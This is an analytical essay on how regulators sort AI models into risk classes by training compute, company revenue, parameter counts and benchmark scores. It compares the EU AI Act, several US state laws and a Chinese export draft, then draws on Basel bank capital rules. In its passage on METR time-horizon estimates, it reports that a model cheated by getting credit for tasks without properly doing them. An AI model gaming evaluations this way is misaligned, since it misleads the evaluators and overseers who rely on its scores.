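How well a compute threshold works as a filter depends largely on what happens to models below it. Careful tests after the filter can correct false alarms but not misses. Tests would show that the harmless Model A from the earlier example needs few safeguards, but nobody would test Model B, the skilled hacker, because it falls below the threshold. Someone who worries mainly about misses should therefore want a low threshold, even if that means more tests, or a separate way to pick out dangerous models below it. In the EU, the Commission has the power to designate such models.

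### What has happened since 2024

Some of the criticism is out of date. Cohere complained in July 2024 that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, so present risks would escape attention. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, in the German magazine digital-magazin.de, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR has put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass that threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Cohere also wanted clearer rules for counting operations, which the Commission's guidelines now provide.

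The more serious criticism, that capability depends on much more than training compute, has held up better. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and so do improvements made after pre-training. If those improvements are equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, a model pre-trained with 2×10^24 FLOP can match an unimproved model at 10^25. If they are equivalent to a twentyfold increase, 5×10^23 is enough. A company's new flagship can therefore be more capable than its predecessor despite using less training compute, in which case the metric ranks the two models in the wrong order.

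DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with low reported training costs, became widely known in early 2025. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that policymakers were considering updating the EU's threshold as a result.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent", creates a bigger gap between compute and capability. Suppose another company has published a parent with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens with 1.2×10^26 FLOP. A developer uses the parent to generate 1 trillion tokens of private training text. This needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 2×10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including the parent's text, which takes another 3×10^24 FLOP.

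Under the EU's rules, the student's training compute is 5×10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The 1.2×10^26 FLOP used to train the parent doesn't count, although the student may have learned many of its abilities from the parent. The Commission's rule is justified on practical grounds, because a small developer often can't know how the owner trained the parent. But it makes the student's training compute a poor guide to what the student can do.

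The position is less clear if one company trains both models. The European Commission still excludes the parent's training compute, but it treats all the work a developer does downstream of a large pre-training run as part of the same model. A supervisor could perhaps use that principle to keep a distilled version in its parent's class.

Training compute also excludes the computing power that a model uses when it runs. Models such as o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and they can often solve harder problems when they have more time. If a user lets a model use a hundred times more operations on each question, its training compute stays the same, so a threshold for training compute doesn't reflect any resulting gain in ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave this as one of their reasons for regulating companies instead of models. A supervisor could measure such gains by giving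 the model ample computing power during testing.

Compute may still matter. The open letter that Uuk summarises attributes a sharp rise in systemic risk in 2026 to the latest models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, mainly because they had become so good at cyberattacks. Anthropic is one of the largest developers, so a supervisor who filtered by compute would look in roughly the right place. This is only loose evidence that compute tracks risk, however, because people examine the largest developers' models most closely and could easily overlook an equally dangerous small one.

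### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the American threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, a developer above it had to tell the government about its training plans, report how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some state laws still use the 10^26 figure.

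The EU set a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. According to Cohere, the figure approximates the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, and the Commission explained that nobody yet understood well enough what models above it could do. The threshold therefore reflects the limits of what people knew in 2023, not an estimate of the compute at which models become dangerous.

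The American threshold is ten times the EU's. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for notable training runs had been growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so these runs would reach the American threshold less than two years after the EU's.

The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission changed the threshold to this value after a public consultation. Its first set of reference models included several below 10^23, but the Commission left those out as unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained them purely for research. The final number therefore depended on which models officials thought the law should cover.

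At this lower threshold, the Commission also lets people set aside the compute figure. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is above the threshold but isn't general-purpose. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

### Which way a threshold should move

The table shows why people who agree that a threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. It starts from a leading model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and applies the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report. The last column assumes that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, which is an invented rate.

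| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute needed to match the 2023 model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1×10^25 | 1×10^25 |
| 2024 | 4×10^25 | 5×10^24 |
| 2025 | 1.6×10^26 | 2.5×10^24 |
| 2026 | 6.4×10^26 | 1.25×10^24 |

The threshold should rise with the middle column if the higher class is for the most advanced models. By 2026, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would use less than a fiftieth of the compute of the largest run, so it would hardly count as advanced. But if the class is for models above a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall with the last column, because developers can reach that level with less and less compute.

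The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this level will change over time. The Act's compute threshold, however, stays the same until someone amends it. As the leading models improve, more and more models therefore exceed the threshold without being advanced in the sense the law intends, and their developers have to contest the presumption of high-impact capabilities one model at a time.

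A rising threshold has a serious drawback, because a dangerous ability doesn't become harmless when newer models surpass it. Suppose a model that could give real help with a biological weapon was among the most advanced in 2024. By 2026 it might be ordinary, and many more developers could build something like it. Whether it is less of a threat depends on what else has changed. Heim and Koessler see better defences, or fewer people who want to misuse a model, as reasons to raise the threshold. They also favour raising it if experience shows that models above it pose little risk, or if it starts to cover many small developers. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

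No single number can cover both the newest models and older kinds of danger, so a supervisor that wants to cover both needs other measures besides training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to identify the most capable models and user counts to identify the most widely used ones, though neither is available early enough to replace compute as a first filter.

### The EU's review

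The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which amends limited parts of an existing law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, according to the text of Article 51 published by the Future of Life Institute.

In early February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The note gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote that outside experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not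 committed to doing so.

The threshold became more consequential on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses, but they didn't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In September, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

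Raising the threshold to 10^26, for example, would take the model with 200 billion parameters out of the higher class, along with many of the models that were about to enter it. That would reduce false alarms and give supervisors more time for the largest models. It would also make the Commission more dependent on designation to catch dangerous models between the old and new thresholds, and the Commission had put off work on the criteria for designation.

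## Company size, test scores and other measures

No training compute threshold can correctly classify both Model A, which is mediocre but took a lot of compute to train, and Model B, which is skilled at hacking but took much less. Lawmakers and companies have therefore tried other measures, mainly company size, model size and test scores.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer. A measure could meet all three criteria and still be a poor guide to danger, so it is worth checking how each one would classify Models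 A and B.

### Regulating the company

Apart from the weaknesses of compute, Ball and Ramakrishnan support classifying companies by comparing medicines with financial services. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does later. A bank's products, by contrast, depend on its daily operations, so a failure there can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI systems are more like the bank's products, because a widely used system needs constant monitoring against new kinds of attack.

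Some dangers come from a combination of models. In one example, a developer has a powerful agent, a model that can carry out long tasks by itself. The agent has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, but a much weaker model at the same developer does. Each might pass its own review, yet the two together could be dangerous. Rules for the whole company can cover both models.

Classifying the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to define how big a change makes a model new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability it has found in anything it trains, stores or deploys.

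Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, so it learns its risk class early. They also expect lawmakers to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They estimate that five to ten companies are at the American frontier.

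Outsiders can check the spending against the company's accounts, but not easily. The sample law counts only work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so someone has to decide how much of the cost of a shared data centre or an engineer's salary to include. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat connected firms as one, such as the common control tests in banking, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt at evasion would be obvious. That seems right about subsidiaries, but questionable allocations of shared costs would be harder to spot.

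A spending threshold treats Models A and B according to who made them. If both come from a company that spends $3 billion a year, both fall under the strict duties. The threshold then catches Model B, and the false alarm about Model A adds relatively little burden because the company needs safety staff and procedures anyway. If each model comes from a start-up, the threshold covers neither and so misses Model B.

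### The small firm with a dangerous model

A start-up could probably afford to build Model B. At Heim and Koessler's estimated 2024 prices, the computing power for its training run would cost about $4 million. Even if staff and failed experiments brought the total to twenty times that, the start-up would spend less than a tenth of the $1 billion in the sample law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about evasion, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. If only a few firms behind the frontier could build a certain kind of dangerous model, lawmakers could write separate company-based rules for those firms. If a great many could, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would also want very large investments in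 protecting critical infrastructure. Even then, Ball and Ramakrishnan favour company-based rules for the largest developers, because the most advanced models may pose dangers that weaker ones don't.

The objection's importance depends largely on how far small firms lag behind the largest developers. If dangerous abilities appear at the largest developers two years before they reach start-ups, a supervisor that watches only the largest developers gets two years' warning. It gets no warning if a start-up develops them first, for example by building a specialised model that the large companies had no interest in.

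California's lawmakers acknowledged this gap in the findings of SB 53. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Three state laws and Anthropic's proposal

California, New York and Illinois all combine company size with training compute. Their definitions are materially identical, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

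Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, has a lower compute threshold and two ways to qualify as a large company.

| Scheme | Training compute | Company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
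| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposal |

In the three states, revenue mostly determines how heavy the duties are. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from using its models internally. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to share the cost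 of the office that administers the law.

Illinois goes furthest. The version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate sent onward requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, and the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. Latham & Watkins describe the enacted law as the first in the country with such a requirement.

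New York used to define a large developer by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company that operates in several states can therefore determine its class in each with much less work.

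The $500 million figure came out of negotiation. A California State Assembly committee analysis (2025) lists the increase from $100 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Anthropic's own figure has also risen since July 2025, when *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a threshold of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. Raising the threshold spares more companies the heavier duties, but it does not make a company with $200 million in revenue any less likely to build a dangerous model.

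A revenue test also misses some large companies. A young developer with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any customers would have only the lighter duties under the state laws, however powerful its models were. Anthropic's proposal would cover such a developer through its research spending. The state test is also slow, because it uses the previous year's revenue. A developer that earned $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029.

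All three state laws put Models A and B outside the frontier class, whoever made them, because both models are below 10^26 FLOP. Model A belongs outside the class, but Model B should be in it. Even a large frontier developer could leave Model B out of its safety framework, which has to cover only models above the compute threshold, so in this respect the state laws regulate companies less than they appear to.

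Anthropic's proposal is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. Under it, a covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models it offers to outside users. The report would therefore include Model B if its developer was covered because of a larger model. If a start-up had developed Model B, the start-up would still not be covered and would not have to report on it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the criteria would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

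*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and industry schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's rules reach smaller models through a lower compute threshold and through designation. It also notes that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those closer to what large developers already do have become law.

A late amendment to California's SB 1047, one of the failed bills, limited it to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, in addition to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Critics had complained that falling prices would bring increasingly ordinary models above the compute threshold, and a threshold in dollars partly corrects for this. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million would buy about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. If the price of an operation halved, it would buy 2.8×10^26, so the effective threshold would double without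 an amendment. Like raising a compute threshold, this suits a law meant to cover the newest models but not one meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger.

### China's draft export catalogue

Under the American schemes, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a size test. China has proposed a list of criteria, any one of which would be enough.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce released draft additions to its catalogue of technologies whose export the government prohibits or restricts. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, analysed the draft the following week. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights (the trained parameters) and source code, if the model met any of these tests:

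- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading" level, which the draft explains as a place in the global top ten in public evaluations.

The catalogue was not yet final when ChinaTalk wrote about it, and the ministries were taking comments for a month. However, companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement. The catalogue is an export control, and ChinaTalk thinks its rules for frontier models are mainly there to protect intellectual property. It is therefore an example of how a government can combine metrics, but not of how it would assign safety duties.

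According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about 2×10^25. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, had more than 2 trillion parameters, so the parameter test covers models that the compute test leaves out.

The two tests differ so much because Chinese developers, who are short of computing power, often build mixtures of experts. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token. By the formula in the previous section, its developer would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, eleven times as many as in the earlier examples. The model would meet the parameter test however little it was trained.

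A developer chooses the number of parameters, so it knows before training whether a model will reach the threshold, and anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public. But the number is only a rough guide to a model's ability and an even rougher guide to its danger. Model B could be quite small. ChinaTalk points out that a developer can also design a model with 1.9 trillion parameters to stay below the threshold.

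Of the three tests, only the top-ten test could cover Model B because of its capabilities. The draft allows for rankings by specialised capability as well as overall performance, so a leading place in a hacking evaluation might be enough. However, it also mentions safety performance, training efficiency and the number of calls users make to a model, so Model A could qualify on popularity alone.

The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and such bodies often disagree. If three organisations each published top-ten lists on five dimensions, the lists would have 150 places, although many models would hold several. Officials would have to decide which lists counted, so the test would rely heavily on their judgement.

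A ranking also keeps up with progress without amendments to the rule. But a model's class then depends on its competitors, so a dangerous model in tenth place could leave the class just because a rival's release pushed it down to eleventh. A developer can't know its place before it has trained the model, and might not keep it for long.

### Test scores

Test scores are closer to measuring what people worry about than money or parameter counts are. Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds for compute, capability and risk. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions and use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

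A capability threshold is an automatic metric only if the rule names a test and a score. If the threshold is "can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon", somebody has to judge whether a model meets it.

OpenAI asked Congress on 9 September for mandatory national safety requirements that are "capability-based". Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wanted the requirements to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups or small developers. He didn't name a test or a score, so the proposal leaves open whether a metric or a person would decide.

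It also combines two criteria that can conflict, a model's capability and its developer's resources. A start-up with Model B should have duties under the first but not the second. OpenAI may expect the most capable models to come only from the largest developers, but Lehane himself warns that models around the world will increasingly approach today's frontier.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* questions OpenAI's motives. It argues that large laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. The exemption for small developers answers part of this criticism, but a company that had just grown large enough to be covered would still face that burden.

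Anthropic keeps compute in its proposal for now. It accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more doubtful, because researchers still disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. They argue that a law should help to settle these questions instead of depending on the answers. They also warn that if strict duties apply only once a developer has found a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for it. A law could reduce this problem by making the tests compulsory, but it would then need another measure, such as compute or company size, to determine which developers they apply to.

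Test scores also come late. A developer can test partly trained versions of a model, but the full score is available only after training, when the developer has already spent the money and the model's weights may already be worth stealing. Scores are easier in principle to check than facts about a finished training run, because an outside evaluator with access to the model can repeat the test but not the training.

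A good hacking test would classify Models A and B correctly but miss a model that is dangerous because of its biology capabilities. A supervisor therefore needs several tests and has to place a model in the high class if it exceeds the threshold on any of them. Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold on each of four independent tests, the chance that it exceeds at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent.

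### How much a score can vary

A threshold for a test score is only as precise as the score, which depends on how people run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve but that used to be very hard for AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The same day, it scored 99.9 percent on a harness with features OpenAI had designed to help it manage its working memory, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With a threshold of 80 percent, the choice of harness would have determined the model's class.

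The score from the standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the higher score shows more of what the model can do with good supporting software. A supervisor who is worried about misuse should probably care more about the higher score, because a capable attacker would use good software too.

Scores also rise so quickly that a threshold can become useless within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 percent. Six months later, Astra reached 62.7 percent on the standard harness. A threshold of 50 percent would have covered none of the leading models at the test's release and at least one by autumn.

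FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, took a little longer to saturate. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated test may still show whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability, but it can no longer separate the strongest models, so it can't show which of them deserves the most scrutiny.

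Epoch corrected FrontierMath because it found errors in 42 percent of the problems. If a law had tied a risk class to the original score, someone would have had to decide whether models classified under the faulty version should keep their class. Neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI-3 measures danger. Tests of dangerous abilities might saturate more slowly, but they also depend on software, correct answers and up-to-date tasks.

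The widest variation is in estimates from METR, a research organisation that measures AI models' "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates differed because METR used different ways of counting runs in which the model cheated by getting credit for a task without properly doing it.

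A model's time horizon is lower if the evaluator counts runs with cheating as failures than if they count as successes. Neither choice is obviously right for setting a risk class. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, and finding a way around the rules of a test is itself a worrying ability.

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. If a law put models with a time horizon of more than 40 hours in the high class, GPT-5.6 Sol would be in the low class on one estimate and in the high class on the other two. To make the threshold automatic, lawmakers would have to decide in advance how to count cheating, including kinds nobody had yet seen, because otherwise the people who ran the test would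 be choosing the model's class.

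## Risk weights in bank regulation

Bank regulators have used numerical risk weights since 1988, far longer than anyone has classified AI models by risk. They started with a few fixed percentages, then let large banks use their own statistical models, and since the 2008 financial crisis they have mostly tried to limit what those models can do. Economists have studied the results loan by loan, so banking provides much better evidence on automatic metrics than AI does.

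The rules concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and other lenders. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 and still repay its depositors in full. More capital makes a bank safer, but shareholders' money usually costs more than deposits, so banks tend to want less of it than supervisors do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, agrees on minimum requirements, which each country writes into its own law. Supervisors also use judgement to rate banks, but the Committee wanted the minimum to come from a calculation.

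### Basel I and the flat weights

Under the first agreement, Basel I (1988), a bank needed capital worth at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the percentage by which a bank multiplies an asset before calculating the capital it needs:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount

| What the bank does with $100 | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Lends it to a company | 100% | $8 |
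| Lends it to a family buying a home | 50% | $4 |
| Lends it to the government of an OECD country | 0% | $0 |

Basel I had only five risk weights, from 0 to 100 percent (Plosser and Santos, 2014, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*). Two accountants who looked at the same bank would get nearly the same answer, so Basel I was close to a pure automatic metric.

But every company in good standing had the same risk weight, whether it was a large, stable manufacturer or a start-up with a lot of debt. Suppose a bank pays 3 percent on deposits and can lend $100 to one of two companies. The safe company pays 4 percent interest, and the bank's expected loss on the loan is 10 cents a year. The risky company pays 7 percent, and the expected loss is $2 a year. Each loan needs $8 of capital, so the bank funds the other $92 with deposits, which cost it $2.76 a year in interest.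 Its expected annual profit is $1.14 on the safe loan and $2.24 on the risky one, or 14 and 28 percent of its capital.

If the rules instead required $4 of capital for the safe loan and $16 for the risky one, the returns would be about 26 and 16 percent, and the safe loan would be more attractive. These numbers are invented, but any flat weight tends to require too much capital for loans to safe companies and too little for loans to risky ones. Deposit insurance makes the problem worse, because insured depositors have little reason to demand more interest from a bank that takes more risk.

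### Basel II and the banks' own models

The Committee proposed a more precise system, Basel II, in 2004. Smaller banks would keep fixed weights, with some adjustment for borrowers with a credit rating. Large banks could use an "internal ratings-based" approach, in which each loan's weight depends on the bank's own estimate of its risk. The argument for this was strong, because a bank knows its borrowers much better than a supervisor does and already estimates their risk when deciding whether to lend and at what price. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the old weights to a flat tax and the new ones to a pollution tax that rises with the damage.

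Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set its capital. This was a lot of work, because many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them.

The calculation has four inputs:

- the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within the next year;
- the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the debt that the bank would then lose;
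- the exposure at default (EAD), which is the amount the borrower would owe at that point;
- the maturity (*M*), which is the remaining length of the loan in years.

In the simpler version of the approach, the bank estimates only PD and takes standard values for LGD and EAD. In the advanced version, it estimates all three. For a loan to a company, the required capital per dollar of exposure is

*K* = LGD × [*N*((*G*(PD) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − PD] × *m*

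*N* is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, and *G* is its inverse. *R* measures how strongly borrowers tend to fail together, and *m* adjusts for maturity:

*R* = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

*m* = (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) / (1 − 1.5 × *b*), with *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The part of the formula that starts with *N* is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula then subtracts PD, because the interest a bank charges should already cover its ordinary losses. The remainder is the unexpected loss, which capital has to absorb. The bank multiplies *K* by EAD to get the capital requirement in dollars, and dividing *K* by 8 percent gives the equivalent risk weight.

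The table gives the result for a three-year loan of $100 with a loss given default (LGD) of 35 percent, using two estimates of the same borrower's probability of default (PD).

| Step | PD of 1.5% | PD of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 0.177 | 0.200 |
| Default rate in the terrible year | 16.85% | 12.57% |
| After subtracting PD | 15.35% | 11.77% |
| After multiplying by LGD | 5.37% | 4.12% |
| *m* | 1.297 | 1.376 |
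| Required capital for $100 | $6.97 | $5.67 |
| Equivalent risk weight | 87% | 71% |

The lower estimate saves $1.30, or 19 percent of the capital, although nothing about the loan has changed. On $50 billion of similar loans, the bank would save $650 million. Basel II originally also multiplied the result by 1.06, which gives weights of 92 and 75 percent. Plosser and Santos report almost the same figures for such a loan, 90 and 75 percent.

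Nobody can directly observe a borrower's probability of default (PD). The borrower either defaults or doesn't, and one with a PD of 1.5 percent will probably pay, as will one with a PD of 0.8 percent. The formula therefore shifts much of the supervisor's discretion to the bank, which saves money whenever its estimate is low.

### Different banks, same borrowers

One way to test the models is to compare several banks' estimates for the same borrowers. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions submitted the estimates they used for a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank covered only the borrowers it had lent to, but the lists overlapped enough for comparison. Because the borrowers were the same, differences in the estimates had to come from the banks' methods or from national rules.

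The banks mostly ranked borrowers in the same order of risk, but they disagreed about how risky each one was. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default (LGD) spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Required capital is proportional to LGD, so a bank that estimates it at 50 percent needs two and a half times as much capital as one that estimates it at 20 percent.

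The Committee also calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change if it used the median risk weights. From a starting ratio of 10 percent, 22 of the 32 banks would stay within one percentage point, two would fall by more than a point (one of them to 7.8 percent), and eight would rise by more than a point (one of them to 11.8 percent). Most of these ten outliers were therefore more cautious than the typical bank. These figures assume that the sampled borrowers represent each bank's other loans to governments, banks and companies, and that the rest of its business is average.

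Much of the disagreement seems to come from a shortage of data. Governments and large companies rarely default, so the banks had few cases from which to estimate losses. The Committee found that some of the outliers had relied largely on expert judgement to adjust their figures for this shortage. Where data were scarce, the inputs to a seemingly automatic formula were therefore based partly on opinion.

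The results of the Committee's wider study of more than 100 banks are more favourable to the models. The study attributes up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights for credit to real differences in what the banks owned, which Basel II intended risk weights to reflect.

### Banks that are short of capital

The Committee's test doesn't show whether banks disagree honestly or because it suits them. Plosser and Santos studied this question using syndicated loans, large loans shared by several banks. American supervisors collect each bank's risk estimates for these loans every quarter. The sample has 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far a bank's PD was from the median for that loan and checked whether the gap was related to the bank's capital.

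One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, and another's were 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio (its core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were on average 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the difference between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point, which is large compared with the median loan's PD of 0.7 percent.

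Plosser and Santos give two reasons to doubt that banks with little capital report low estimates simply because their managers are sincerely relaxed about risk. First, the pattern persists when they compare each bank with itself at other times, which controls for any lasting difference in attitude. Second, the PDs of banks with little capital explain less of the interest rates they charge, which suggests that these banks knew things about their borrowers that they left out of the estimates.

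Still, the study compares banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so it can't show whose were right. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet set their official requirements. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, also uses estimates that banks report to the Federal Reserve for the same loan. It traces the disagreement partly to different credit models and private information, as well as to incentives.

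### When the estimate starts to count

Behn and colleagues could compare estimates with actual defaults. German supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time after 2007, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose PD determined its capital and others whose PD didn't. A company might have one loan of each kind from two different banks, and both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year.

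For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default (PD) was 22 to 29 percent lower when it was used to set the bank's required capital. At the median PD, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The PDs used to set capital were also well below the actual default rates, a bias not found in the other estimates. Behn and colleagues roughly calculate that using actual default rates would have required the banks to hold €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

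The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they did not believe their own estimates.

There is less evidence of outright falsification. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated probability of default (PD) didn't change significantly, and the understatement was worse for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues conclude that the new incentives affected how well the models worked. That kind of bias is difficult to police because there is no altered figure for a supervisor to find.

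The difference in underreporting between safe and risky borrowers is weaker evidence than it seems. The curve that converts PD into capital is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Behn and colleagues find the most underreporting among safe borrowers and see this as a sign that banks respond to the incentive. Plosser and Santos find larger gaps among risky borrowers and also attribute this to the curve, because a bank has to cut a high PD by more to save the same amount. The studies measure the gap differently, so both findings may be correct, but they give little support to a theory that can explain either pattern. The comparison between estimates that counted toward capital requirements and estimates that didn't is much more convincing.

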